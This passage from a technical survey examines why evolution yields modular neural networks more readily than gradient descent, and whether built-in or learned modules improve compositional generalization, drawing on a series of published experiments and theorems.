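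Whether features share a unit can also depend on the starting weights. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues showed that random initial weights can assign several features to one unit, and that noise or a sparsity penalty can preserve this arrangement even when the network has enough units to separate them. Training from a particular starting point may therefore fail to separate the features even if separating them would give the lowest loss.

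### How much data modules require

The weighted-activity penalty produces modules only when there is enough training data. Qian and colleagues varied the number of inputs, D, with one function per input, and found that the number of examples needed for D modules to appear grew exponentially with D.

They explain the growth by what the network has to discover. To learn that output 1 ignores input 2, it needs examples close enough together to show how the output changes as each input varies. Suppose each input has a range of length L, and examples are close enough when they lie within a box of side d. Estimating the effects of all D inputs takes about βD examples in one box, where β is greater than 1 and allows for error. A box fills only (d/L)^D of the whole space, so the total is about

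N ≈ β · D · (L/d)^D.

If the box covers half the range of each input, the network needs about 64β examples for 4 inputs, 2,048β for 8 and 21 million β for 20. A learner that already knew the structure could treat the task as D separate one-input problems, so it would not need more examples as D grew.

Qian and colleagues trained networks without multiplicative noise, then tested them with it. Networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty made smaller errors than those trained with an L2 penalty, but only when they had enough training examples. This advantage emerged together with the modules. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs can cancel exactly during training, and noise disrupts the cancellation.

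Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculated how many fewer training examples a network needs if it has the right modules from the beginning. They modelled networks as linear functions of their parameters and assumed that the task was a sum of functions, each depending on a few directions in the input. Under these assumptions, an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the number of input dimensions grows, while a suitably structured modular network needs the same number however many dimensions the input has. Experiments with ordinary ReLU networks broadly matched the predicted trends.

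Training does not reliably match a modular network's modules to those of the task, so Boopathy and colleagues developed a separate learning rule to align them. With the weighted-activity penalty, a network can learn this match without being given the task's structure, but only after training on the exponentially large number of examples that modules were supposed to make unnecessary. Qian and colleagues suggest that brains avoid the problem by inheriting modular circuits that have already evolved, and also tested networks built with modules from the start.

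## Why evolution and gradient descent can build different networks

Gradient descent has come closest to producing the modules seen in the evolution experiments when researchers combined it with a search over discrete changes. Evolution and gradient descent differ in what they reward, how they change weights and which solutions they can reach, and most experiments vary several of these at once.

### Selection for fast adaptation

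According to Kashtan and colleagues, modules evolve under MVG because repeated switching favours networks that adapt quickly, even if they do no better on the current goal. A gradient step updates one network without comparing it to others, using only the slope of the current loss. The step is the same whether the next goal requires changing one bias or a thousand weights.

Gradient descent can still find a solution that suits several goals. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) studied classifiers that sort inputs by a weighted sum, training them on one task after another with a fixed number of steps on each. If a single classifier can get every task right, cycling through the tasks leads to the one that separates every task's classes by the widest margin. Training on one task alone can lead to a very different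 classifier. If no classifier can get every task right, cycling leads to the minimum of the combined loss. For AND and OR without a cue, that minimum is a compromise that gets neither goal right.

In both cases, switching ends up where training on all the tasks at once would. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, calculated how closely the two agree over a pair of steps. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the losses L₁ and L₂, and let h be the step size. One step on each task, in random order, approximately follows the slope of

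L₁ + L₂ + (h/4) · (|g₁|² + |g₂|²).

The extra terms favour regions where both losses are shallow. If the tasks always come in the same order, there is another term, the Lie bracket of the two gradients, which changes sign when the order is reversed. A single step on the combined loss adds (h/2) · g₁ · g₂, which slightly favours places where the two gradients oppose each other. Neither version has a term that favours being close to a solution of the next goal.

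Meta-learning adds that reward, which makes it the closest gradient-based counterpart of MVG. One well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), looks for starting weights φ that minimize the average of

L_τ(U_τ(φ)),

where τ is a randomly chosen task and U_τ(φ) is the set of weights after a few training steps on it. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, illustrate the difference with sine waves of random height and phase. The average of all the waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on all of them at once learns to output zero. A meta-trained network also starts out with an output of roughly zero, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points of a new wave, it closely matches the whole wave. The two networks begin with nearly the same behaviour and differ in how easily they change.

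Nichol and colleagues also introduced a simpler method, Reptile, which trains on one task for several steps, then moves the starting weights only a fraction of the way towards the result. Their analysis shows that this increases the dot product between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that learning from one batch helps with the others. It does not align the gradients of different tasks. *Sequential Reptile* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) achieved that by picking a random task for each of the steps between updates to the starting weights. On questions in nine languages, this method averaged an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) of 78.5, compared with 77.5 for Reptile and 76.5 for ordinary multitask training.

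It is tempting to conclude that ordinary goal switching aligns gradients too, because Sequential Reptile with r = 1 is just gradient descent on tasks in random order. Extending Dherin's calculation to other values of r shows otherwise. For two inner steps, the effective loss is

L₁ + L₂ + (rh/4) · (|g₁|² + |g₂|²) − ((1 − r)h/2) · g₁ · g₂.

The last term rewards alignment between the tasks' gradients, and it vanishes at r = 1. The pressure to align therefore comes from moving only part of the way to the trained weights, which ordinary training never does. Alignment would also be an odd way to get modules, since the gradients of two tasks that use entirely separate weights have a dot product of zero.

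Slow switching may come closer to selecting for adaptability. Nichol and colleagues argue informally that Reptile moves towards the nearest solution of each task in turn and so settles near the solutions of all of them. With r = 1 and long intervals, the network would jump from a solution of one goal to the nearest solution of the other. If the sets of solutions are flat, as in a linear model, repeated jumps lead to where the two sets are closest. Gradient descent could then find a network that needs little change after each switch, without any selection between networks. This isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network, because its solution sets are curved.

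But for gradient descent, "little change" means a short distance in weight space, which can involve small changes to every weight. Changing 100 weights by 0.1 each covers the same Euclidean distance as changing one weight by 1. Evolution might need 100 mutations to make the first change but only one to make the second, so only evolution should strongly favor the single large change.

Training for adaptability can nonetheless leave many weights fixed. *Learning where to learn* (2021) reports that MAML does almost as well on standard tests when only the last layer adapts. Its method then lets meta-learning choose which weights to stop changing. The resulting networks changed fewer weights and beat both ordinary MAML and the last-layer version when the new tasks came from a different source. In a related method that learns a separate learning rate for each weight, a large fraction of the rates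 fell to zero. Although the changes can be sparse, the fixed weights may still not form separate modules, because a last layer can switch goals by recombining mixtures such as x + y and x − y, as in the two-digit task.

### Adding, multiplying and deleting

The way evolution changes weights can produce modules even when the goal stays the same. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a weight, the usual choice in simulations, with mutations that multiply the weight by a random number. They argue that multiplication models biology better because biological mutations tend to change the strength of a molecular interaction by some percentage.

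In Friedlander and colleagues' simplest model, two weights had to add up to 1. When mutations were added to the weights, the population spread out along the line of solutions. When mutations multiplied the weights, the population gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), because a weight close to zero barely changes when multiplied and so tends to stay there. They then evolved populations of 500 linear two-layer networks without a connection cost. Each network was a pair of matrices, A and B, whose product had to equal a target matrix. When the target was the identity matrix, which copies each input to its own output, both kinds of mutation solved the task, but only multiplicative mutations made A and B modular, with one hidden unit per signal.

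The result did not depend on mutations weakening connections more often than they strengthened them. It also held under a symmetric rule, in which a mutation was as likely to halve a weight as to double it. *Correction* (2015) gives the random factor for this rule as LN(0, σ). But added mutations also led to sparse networks if the weights could not be negative, and multiplied mutations failed to produce modules if selection was too strict. Weights must be able to drift somewhat before they can get stuck near zero. Gradient descent without noise does not allow this drift, because the slope is zero everywhere along a set of perfect solutions, so the weights stop where they first reach it.

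Gradient descent adds a small number to each weight, so it looks like the less favourable kind of mutation. It behaves more like multiplication when a connection's strength is itself a product of trainable numbers. Suppose each strength w is positive and is the product of k equal factors. Small gradient steps on the factors then change w at a rate proportional to

−k · w^(2 − 2/k) · ∂L/∂w.

With k = 1 this is ordinary gradient descent, while with k = 2 a weight changes at a rate proportional to w, so weak connections change slowly. Mutations that multiply a weight by a random factor correspond to the limit of large k. This is because, when mutations are small, selection changes a weight in proportion to the variance of its mutations, which is proportional to w² for this kind of mutation.

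The table applies this to Friedlander and colleagues' simplest model. The two strengths start at 0.001 and 0.000512, and gradient descent trains them to add up to 1.

| Factors in each strength | First strength at the end | Second strength at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With three factors, a starting ratio of 2 to 1 grows to about 42 to 1. A signal in a deep network passes through a product of weights, so we might expect depth to make gradient descent build sparse, modular networks by default.

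This doesn't follow, because the calculation gives every connection its own factors, whereas paths through a real network share them. In Friedlander and colleagues' two-matrix model, rotating the hidden layer at the start of training rotates every later step of gradient descent by the same angle. The usual random starting weights favour no particular angle, so neither does the trained network, and a hidden layer that keeps the signals apart is no more likely than one that mixes them. Mutations that multiply weights break this symmetry because they act on individual weights. ReLU units break it too, but that alone doesn't make training favour the separated arrangement.

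An experimenter could give gradient descent the multiplicative rule by writing each weight as a product of two parameters, w = u · v. The experiment would need to omit any L2 penalty on u and v. The smallest value of u² + v² for a given w is 2|w|, so the penalty would act as an L1 penalty on w, making it hard to separate the effect of the multiplicative rule from that of a connection cost.

Plain gradient descent does not delete connections. Clune and colleagues' control with extra deletions showed that deletion alone is not enough to produce modules in the retina task. Deletion may matter more when combined with a connection cost, as it did in the pruning experiments.

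### Searching in many dimensions

The AI Safety Camp team argued that if only a module with a tenth of the weights has to change after the goal switches, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. But neither evolution nor gradient descent starts with information about which tenth that is. Mutations still fall on the whole network, and gradient descent still computes the slope for every weight. The difficulty for evolution depends more on how many weights have to change together.

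In a network with 100 weights, a mutation of one random weight has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the one that needs to change. If two particular weights must change together before performance improves, mutating a random pair hits them about once in 5,000 attempts. With three weights, the chance is about 1 in 160,000, and the mutations must also be the right size. Under evolution, a modular network that needs one change therefore has a large advantage over a non-modular network that needs three. Gradient descent can move three weights as easily as one, so the non-modular network may be at little disadvantage. The difference between the methods shrinks if each change helps by itself, because evolution can then make the changes one at a time.

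A reader of the team's posts suggested that several small parts should be easier to train than one large network. The team replied that the optimizer uses only the overall loss, so it may spoil a part that already works while another part is failing. This is a problem for evolution, which gives each network one score. A mutation that improves the left detector can disappear from the population because the same network also got a worse right detector. Backpropagation computes a separate slope for each weight. If two modules feed separate outputs and the loss adds up their errors, the slopes in one module don't depend on the other's errors. In the retina task, the two detectors share an output, so the slopes in each detector do depend on the other.

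The strongest objection to the dimensionality argument applies to both evolution and gradient descent. For any particular pair of goals, some non-modular network may need as few changes as the modular one. The network that only counts objects, for example, needs as few for AND and OR. Clune and colleagues' modular networks did adapt faster to a switch they had never encountered, but selection cannot favour a network for adapting to a switch that none of its ancestors went through. The argument therefore holds only if the goals are varied, as in randomly sampled MVG.

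The team also considered whether size alone could make networks modular. If tuning every interaction becomes impossible in a large network, training might find only solutions with few interactions. They noted that this would fit the contrast between the tangled networks of 2005 and the apparent modularity of much larger modern ones. Evidence from simple models gives the idea little support. In Friedlander and colleagues' simulations, with a constant mutation rate per weight, the time to reach a good solution grew roughly as the size of the matrices to the power 1.4, which is far from making large networks impossible to tune. Patil and colleagues trained wider networks by gradient descent and found that the computation spread over nearly all the available units.

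### Broad minima

A solution that still works after small changes to its weights lies in a broad minimum of the loss. If modular solutions had broader minima, both evolution and gradient descent might favour them. Under evolution, most mutated offspring of a network in a broad minimum still perform well, so its lineage survives. Gradient descent favours shallow regions through the terms in |g₁|² and |g₂|² in Dherin's formula, and it is also more likely to reach a broad minimum from a random starting point.

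In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team reported that modular solutions seemed to be broader in small networks trained on the retina problem. They gave no figures and asked others to replicate the result. Team member Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues later offered a theoretical reason. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues heuristically that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate, meaning their weights can change in more ways without affecting the loss.

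A toy case shows how this could work. Suppose a network has two modules, each with one adjustable number, x or y, between −1 and 1. If the modules do not interact, every combination of x and y gives the same loss. If an interaction adds x²y² to the loss, either number can still vary freely while the other is zero, but the loss rises when both are nonzero. The loss then stays below 0.0001 for only about 6 per cent of combinations, compared with all of them before. A random search is therefore far more likely to find the network without the interaction.

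Modular solutions don't always have broader minima. In the linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs, rotating the hidden layer also rotates the space of weights, which leaves every curvature of the loss unchanged, so the modular solution and the fully mixed one have equally broad minima. In ReLU networks, breadth also depends on how each unit is scaled. Dividing a unit's outgoing weights by 10 and multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes the loss 100 times more sharply curved in the outgoing weights. Comparing the breadth of minima therefore requires fixing the scale of the units first.

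Friedlander and colleagues point out that almost all exact solutions in their two-matrix model are non-modular, and Kashtan and colleagues make a similar point about evolution in general. A modular solution could therefore be broader than any single non-modular one and still be less likely to be found than the non-modular ones combined. Under gradient descent, the preference for shallow slopes also disappears once a network fits every training example perfectly, because all the gradients are then zero. The preference can influence the route to a solution, but it cannot move the network from a non-modular perfect solution to a modular one.

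Broad minima could produce modules under either method, so they explain a difference between evolution and gradient descent only if one method responds to breadth more strongly than the other. Evolution may well respond more strongly, because large mutations test a wide neighbourhood around each network, while small gradient steps test a narrow one. The team's retina result does not settle this, since it concerns the solutions and not how often each method finds them.

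### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared evolution and gradient descent directly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They took networks that had evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, and trained new networks by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. A finished picture therefore shows the network's response to every possible input. The activity of each hidden unit also forms a picture, which shows what that unit contributes.

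In the evolved network that draws a skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Later units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest of the skull stays intact. The gradient-trained network draws a practically identical skull, but its hidden units show irregular patches, and the two sides don't match until the output layer. Changing its weights distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem without moving the apple, whereas changing one in the gradient-trained network often alters the stem, body and colour together.

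Kumar and colleagues call the disorganized kind of network fractured and entangled. A fractured network computes the same thing separately in several places. In an entangled network, functions that should be independent interfere with one another. Only entanglement is the opposite of functional modularity as other experiments measure it. For example, a network that draws the two halves of a skull with two separate modules could still count as fractured, because it computes the same shape twice.

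Kumar and colleagues checked several alternative explanations. Networks made only of ReLU units were also disorganized. The original networks were still disorganized when the researchers looked at combinations of units instead of single ones, or changed many weights at once in random directions. The check on combinations matters because Saha and colleagues found tasks that used separate directions of activity but not separate units. The published examples of weight changes were selected to show both methods at their best, but Kumar and colleagues also released the complete set for all three pictures. They did not calculate a modularity score or remove groups of units, so the evidence rests on how the pictures look.

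The comparison is weaker evidence about the optimizer than it appears, because the networks had very different histories. Picbreeder users didn't have to aim for a skull. They chose parents from 15 pictures at a time, based on what looked interesting. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between its 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull. People tend to like symmetrical pictures, so their choices gave the search information that the final picture does not contain. Gradient descent had only the finished skull as a target, and reduced the squared error of its 256-by-256 pixels for 100,000 steps. The three pictures are also among the site's notable successes, not a random sample of what evolution produces.

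Some evidence suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than evolution itself. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. The optimizer was the same and the goal was different, which suggests that the optimizer did not cause the difference in size, though a larger network is not necessarily more tangled.

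Differences in architecture also complicate the comparison. NEAT starts with small networks and adds units and connections, choosing an activation function for each unit. When Kumar and colleagues gave gradient descent the evolved wiring with fresh random weights, it got stuck and failed to draw the skull in all three attempts. For the main comparison, they therefore converted the wiring into a standard network with fully connected layers, which could reproduce the evolved computation exactly with the right weights. This means an organized solution was available to gradient descent. But the conversion also added many connections that the evolved network didn't have, and no evolved population started from the same dense network.

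The skull is best read as showing only that an orderly network can produce the same outputs, and that gradient descent from a random start did not find one. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce similar disorder, and they leave open whether gradient descent could avoid it under a different kind of training.

### An experiment that would isolate the optimizer

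A fair test would keep the task, the architecture, the starting weights and the loss the same, and change only how the weights are updated and which networks are kept. Networks would train on the retina problem under three schedules: a fixed goal, a goal that alternates between AND and OR, and goals drawn at random. Ten logical functions depend on both the left and the right detector. Four of them, such as "left AND NOT right", depend on which side an object is on, so a network that only counts objects would fail on them. Some of the others, such as XOR, need an extra hidden unit or two in the final stage.

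Each schedule would be tested with three ways of changing weights. The first is ordinary gradient descent. The other two use trial and error, keeping a change only if it lowers the current loss. One adds to the weights, and the other multiplies them. In half of the runs, the networks would train independently. In the other half, the networks with the lowest loss shortly after each switch would replace those with the highest.

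| Comparison | Difference it isolates |
|---|---|
| Independent networks and networks that replace one another | Selection for fast adaptation |
| Gradient steps and added random changes | Following the slope instead of trial and error |
| Added and multiplied changes | The mutation rule |
| Small and large random changes | The size of the jumps |

The last comparison also checks the whole design. Whitelam and colleagues proved that very small random mutations are equivalent to noisy gradient descent, so trial and error with tiny added changes should produce much the same networks as gradient steps. If modules appear only as the changes grow, the size of the changes is responsible. If modules appear under gradient descent as soon as the networks that adapt fastest replace the slowest, gradient descent lacked selection for adaptability, which engineers could add to ordinary training.

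To compare evolution with gradient descent, researchers would have to use networks at the same loss, because a gradient step isn't equivalent to a mutation, and measure both structural and functional modularity. Some runs should start from a hand-built modular network. If modules survive in these runs but never form in the others, that would mean the method can keep a modular solution but cannot find one. If the modules decay, that would mean the method would lose a modular solution even if it found one.

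## Whether modular networks generalize better to new combinations

Clune and colleagues' evolved modular networks adapted quickly when the goal changed. Modules might also help a network handle new inputs when the goal stays the same. For example, a network trained only on red squares and blue circles might correctly handle a blue square. Researchers call this compositional generalization, which means performing correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

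The idea that modules help networks generalize to new combinations covers three claims. The first is that a network generalizes better if an engineer builds the right modules into it. The second is that modules that form during training improve generalization. The third, and strongest, is that any network that generalizes well must contain modules. Most experiments test built-in modules, but predictions about networks trained in the ordinary way depend on the second and third claims.

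### Forty values and 10,000 combinations

Suppose a task has four independent inputs with ten possible values each, and four outputs that each depend on one input. There are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations, but only 4 × 10 = 40 individual input values to learn. A network with a separate module for each input could cover all 40 in ten examples, with every input set to 1 in the first example, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10. It could then handle the other 9,990 combinations correctly.

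A fully connected network can't learn from the same ten examples which input controls which output. One example is a linear network with 40 input units, one for each of the ten values of each of the four inputs, no hidden layer, and all weights starting at zero. The four units for the value 2 are always on together in these examples, so gradient descent gives them equal weights, and likewise for the other values. If output 1 should copy input 1, the network learns to output the average of all four inputs. Given the new combination (2, 4, 6, 8), it outputs 5 instead of 2.

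More varied examples would solve this problem without modules. The 40 weights leading to an output can produce only 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 independent effects, so 37 well-chosen examples determine the right answer for all 10,000 combinations. The usual comparison of 40 with 10,000 is therefore between a modular network and a lookup table, the worst case for a network without modules. A network with hidden layers can represent interactions between the inputs, so the number of examples it needs is somewhere between these extremes and depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

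### Linear networks with a shortcut

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what linear networks learn when they can fit the data using either a general rule or a shortcut. In a typical dataset, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. Three inputs give the object's size, shape and colour, each coded as 1 or −1, and another set of inputs identifies the object by its position. Some outputs are left or right turns that follow from the features, and others are labels unique to each object. A network can work out the turns from the features or memorize them by position, but only the first method works for new objects.

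The feature rule requires much less data. A linear network must be trained on all eight objects to learn the whole task, but it can learn the turns from three objects with linearly independent features. Three objects chosen at random meet this condition 57 per cent of the time, and four include such a set 91 per cent of the time.

Jarvis and colleagues call a mapping systematic if the turns depend only on the features and the features affect only the turns. They proved that fully connected linear networks trained by gradient descent do not learn a systematic mapping on any dataset in the family they studied. Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden layers did not help if both layers received all the inputs. The mapping became systematic only when they also separated the inputs, so that one module connected features to turns and another connected positions to labels. Giving the feature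 module even some of the position information made the mapping unsystematic again.

A network can fail to meet this strict definition and still give correct answers. Suppose a linear network starts with tiny weights and trains on four of the eight objects, chosen so that their features are uncorrelated. If each position input is as strong as a feature, the network learns to produce 4/5 of each turn signal from the feature and 1/5 from the position. For a new object, the position input has had no training, so the signal is 0.8 instead of 1, but the agent still turns the right way. Stronger position inputs reduce this signal further. If their squared strength is 12 instead of 1, it falls to 0.25.

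The researchers also tested convolutional networks on pictures of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to identify each digit and also pick the full three-digit number from 1,000 options. Giving each task its own convolutional layers brought the test error on individual digits close to zero, while a network with shared layers did much worse. Neither network generalized well on the full numbers. The separate layers for identifying digits still processed all three digits together, so the experiment shows the benefit of separating a memorization task from a general one, but not the benefit of having a module for each digit.

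The researchers chose the wiring and kept the task the same, so the improvement in these experiments came from the modular wiring. That wiring also gave the network information about the task that the ordinary network had to learn. The proof that modules are necessary covers only linear networks on this family of datasets.

### Networks built with the right modules

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* tested built-in modules on nonlinear tasks of the form

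f(x₁, x₂) = χ(ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)),

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are functions of one variable. The modular network processed x₁ and x₂ separately before combining them. A control network had the same narrow layer at the point where the signals combine, but its first layer mixed the inputs. Another control was fully connected throughout.

In the main test, the networks learned a bell-shaped function,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)),

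inside a circle of radius 1. They trained only on points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign, then had to predict the function where the signs differed. Each input on its own covered the same range in training and testing, so only the combinations were new. The modular network's error on the new quadrants nearly matched its training error, and its two modules had learned to square their inputs. Both controls fitted the training data but made much larger errors in the new quadrants. When Qian and colleagues varied the share of the circle used for training, the controls came close to the right function everywhere only when they had almost the whole circle.

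The modular network also did well on random combinations of sine waves when the training and test data came from separate regions of the input space. The control with a narrow layer did badly, so the benefit came from keeping the inputs separate at first, not just from the narrow layer.

Even with the right wiring, the modular network learned the wrong function in two or three of 20 runs at a given setting, although it fitted all the training data. As a simplified example, suppose each module outputs x² for a positive input and −x² for a negative one, and the final stage ignores the sign of their sum. At (0.5, 0.5) the modules both output 0.25, and at (−0.5, −0.5) they both output −0.25, so the network's answer is correct in both cases. At (0.5, −0.5), the two signals cancel and the network outputs 1, while the correct value is about 0.37. The researchers excluded the five highest and five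 lowest errors in each group of 20 from their averages, which removed these failures from the comparison.

They also found that modules need enough depth to compute their functions without relying on later layers. On a task with four separate functions, networks with shallow modules computed part of each function in the fully connected layers that followed. Modules with at least two layers computed nearly all of each function themselves, even when the later layers were deeper.

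### Fitting the modules to the task

In these tests, the researchers knew which inputs belonged together. Boopathy and colleagues developed their learning rule for cases where an engineer knows the general form of the modules but not which part of the input each should handle. The rule chooses each module's view of the input before ordinary training begins. It adjusts that view to make

yᵀ K⁻¹ y

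as small as possible, where y is the list of correct answers and K records how similar each pair of training examples looks to the module. If two examples look almost identical but have different answers, only large weights can separate them, and the score is high. For two examples with answers 1 and −1, the score is 2 when they look completely different and 20 when their similarity is 0.9.

In the main test, each input combined several CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network had to classify all of them at once. The table gives results for six photographs, including a version in which no combination of classes appeared in both training and testing. It also shows the error on a separate task of predicting a sum of wave functions whose inputs are distances from unknown points.

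| Network in Boopathy and colleagues | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, new class combinations | Test loss, wave task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not modular | 42.92% | 42.56% | 1.302 |
| Modular, random start | 45.66% | 45.26% | 0.555 |
| Modular, fitted start | 50.49% | 49.90% | 0.393 |

The fitted modules gave the best accuracy on new combinations, but their lead was just as large in the ordinary test. With a million training examples and a million possible class combinations, about 63 per cent of the combinations in the ordinary test should also have appeared in training. Removing this overlap lowered every network's accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. The modules made the networks better at recognizing photographs, and that improvement carried over to new combinations. The non-modular network had hardly any particular weakness with new combinations for the modules to fix.

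Part of the gain may come from sharing weights. All the modules in the photograph task had the same weights, so what a module learned about cats in one position also applied to the other five. The benefit of the fitted start is less certain on the wave task, where the margins of error for the two modular networks overlap.

Having modules is not always an advantage. On a simpler wave task, where each function depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, the ordinary network outperformed the randomly initialized modular one. Contrary to Boopathy and colleagues' theory, even their fitted networks needed more data as the number of input dimensions grew. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

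### Why modules fail to specialize

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models to find out whether modules specialize by themselves. They generated data from between 2 and 32 known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label c for the current rule, and the correct output is α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, and their output was

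ŷ = Σ p_m · ŷ_m,

where ŷ_m is the answer from module m and p_m is that module's share of the output.

| How the network used modules | Share of experiments in which it did best |
|---|---|
| The experimenters assigned one module to each rule | 61.4% |
| It learned the shares from the rule label alone | 20.5% |
| It had no separate modules | 10.8% |
| It learned the shares from the whole input | 7.3% |

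The network in the last row is the usual kind of modular network, trained end to end. It beat the ordinary network in 59.6 per cent of direct comparisons, but in those cases one of the guided networks usually did even better. Assigning the modules helped most when there were many rules, and with only a few, the ordinary network was often as good.

Mittal and colleagues found that networks trained end to end often left some modules unused while others handled several rules, a failure called collapse. Collapse worsened as the number of rules grew. Selecting modules based only on the rule label reduced collapse but did not eliminate it.

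The output formula suggests a reason. With squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to module m's answer is p_m · (ŷ − t), where t is the correct answer. A module with a share of 0.9 therefore gets a correction nine times as large as one with a share of 0.1. It improves faster, which can increase its share further. In Sandbrink and colleagues' gated networks, similar feedback helped each module settle on one task. Here it can also let one module take over several rules. The loss doesn't penalize this, because every module receives the rule label and can learn more than one rule if it has enough capacity.

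These results concern networks that had modules by design but had to learn what each should do. They do not directly measure compositional generalization, because the tests outside the training distribution used larger inputs or longer sequences. The networks also trained on new data at every step, so the experiments can't show whether specialization reduces the amount of data needed.

### Which combinations the training tasks must include

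Even a network that fits its training tasks perfectly may not have learned parts that it can recombine. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, studied when the training tasks rule this out. They used hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network. A "teacher" hypernetwork stores M sets of weights, Θ₁ to Θ_M, and creates each task by mixing a few of them:

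W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M.

A "student" hypernetwork receives examples from each task but not the mixture z. The researchers call each set of weights a module, but these are not modules in the structural sense, because all the sets act on the same units and a network with the mixed weights W need not have separate groups of units.

Suppose the teacher has six modules and combines two at a time. If training covers the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6, the student encounters every module but can still fail on the pair 1–6. Its first hidden unit might do a job in modules 1 to 3 that its second hidden unit does in modules 4 to 6. This causes no errors in training, because no training task mixes the two groups, but adding module 1 to module 6 combines weights meant for different jobs. Including the pair 3–4 in training connects the groups and forces the student to use the same arrangement in all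 six modules.

Schug and colleagues proved that a student network that fits its training tasks perfectly will handle every combination of modules under three main conditions. Each module must appear in training, the training combinations must connect all the modules, and the student must not be larger than the teacher network. Without the size limit, a student could store a separate solution for every training task. With six modules, three varied tasks from each of five pairs that connect them all are enough. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the solution.

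Under the theorem, the student can generalize perfectly even if each of its modules is a weighted mixture of the teacher's modules, much as x + y and x − y carry the same information as x and y. A person might therefore not recognize the student's modules.

In experiments with limited data, hypernetworks did well on unseen combinations, while the meta-learning methods MAML and ANIL, which have no built-in modules, did not. ANIL adapts only the last layer. The hypernetworks also did better when an agent in a small grid world faced new combinations of maze, object, action and location. But they had trouble with tasks that combined more modules than any training task had. When training left out one module entirely, they did worse than MAML and ANIL.

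A network does not become compositional just because a hypernetwork generates its weights. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested hypernetworks on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles that require transforming a row of coloured cells. The generated weights worked on new examples of a known transformation, but the hypernetworks produced almost no completely correct answers on new combinations of known transformations.

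### Ordinary networks with enough tasks

The strongest evidence against the claim that networks need built-in modules comes from *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary fully connected ReLU networks on tasks from the same kind of teacher, giving each network an input and a description of the current task. Large enough networks trained on enough tasks performed almost perfectly on combinations they had never seen. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

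One experiment used 16 teacher modules, with up to three in each task. The researchers described the tasks in several ways and also tested whether a linear formula could predict which teacher modules were in use, from either the description or the network's third hidden layer. All the scores in the table are R² values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Form of the task description | New combinations | Modules read from the description | Modules read from the hidden layer |
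|---|---|---|---|
| Direct list of modules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| List scrambled by another network | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Examples of the task | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

When the network received only examples of a task, a linear formula could extract the task's modules from the hidden layer but not from the input, so the network had computed which modules the task contained.

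Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network can approximate any such teacher to within an error of ε with a number of units on the order of 1/√ε + M. Memorizing every combination requires a network that grows exponentially. This difference may explain why larger networks generalized better, even though they could also memorize more. Like the earlier theorem, the proof shows that a good solution exists but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

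MAML and ANIL were tested under different conditions, which may explain the apparent conflict between their failure and these results. In most of Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, the network received a complete task description, whereas MAML and ANIL adapted a network's weights using a small set of examples. Redhardt and colleagues also sampled new data throughout training. They acknowledge that architecture still affects how much data a network needs, and in their tests transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks.

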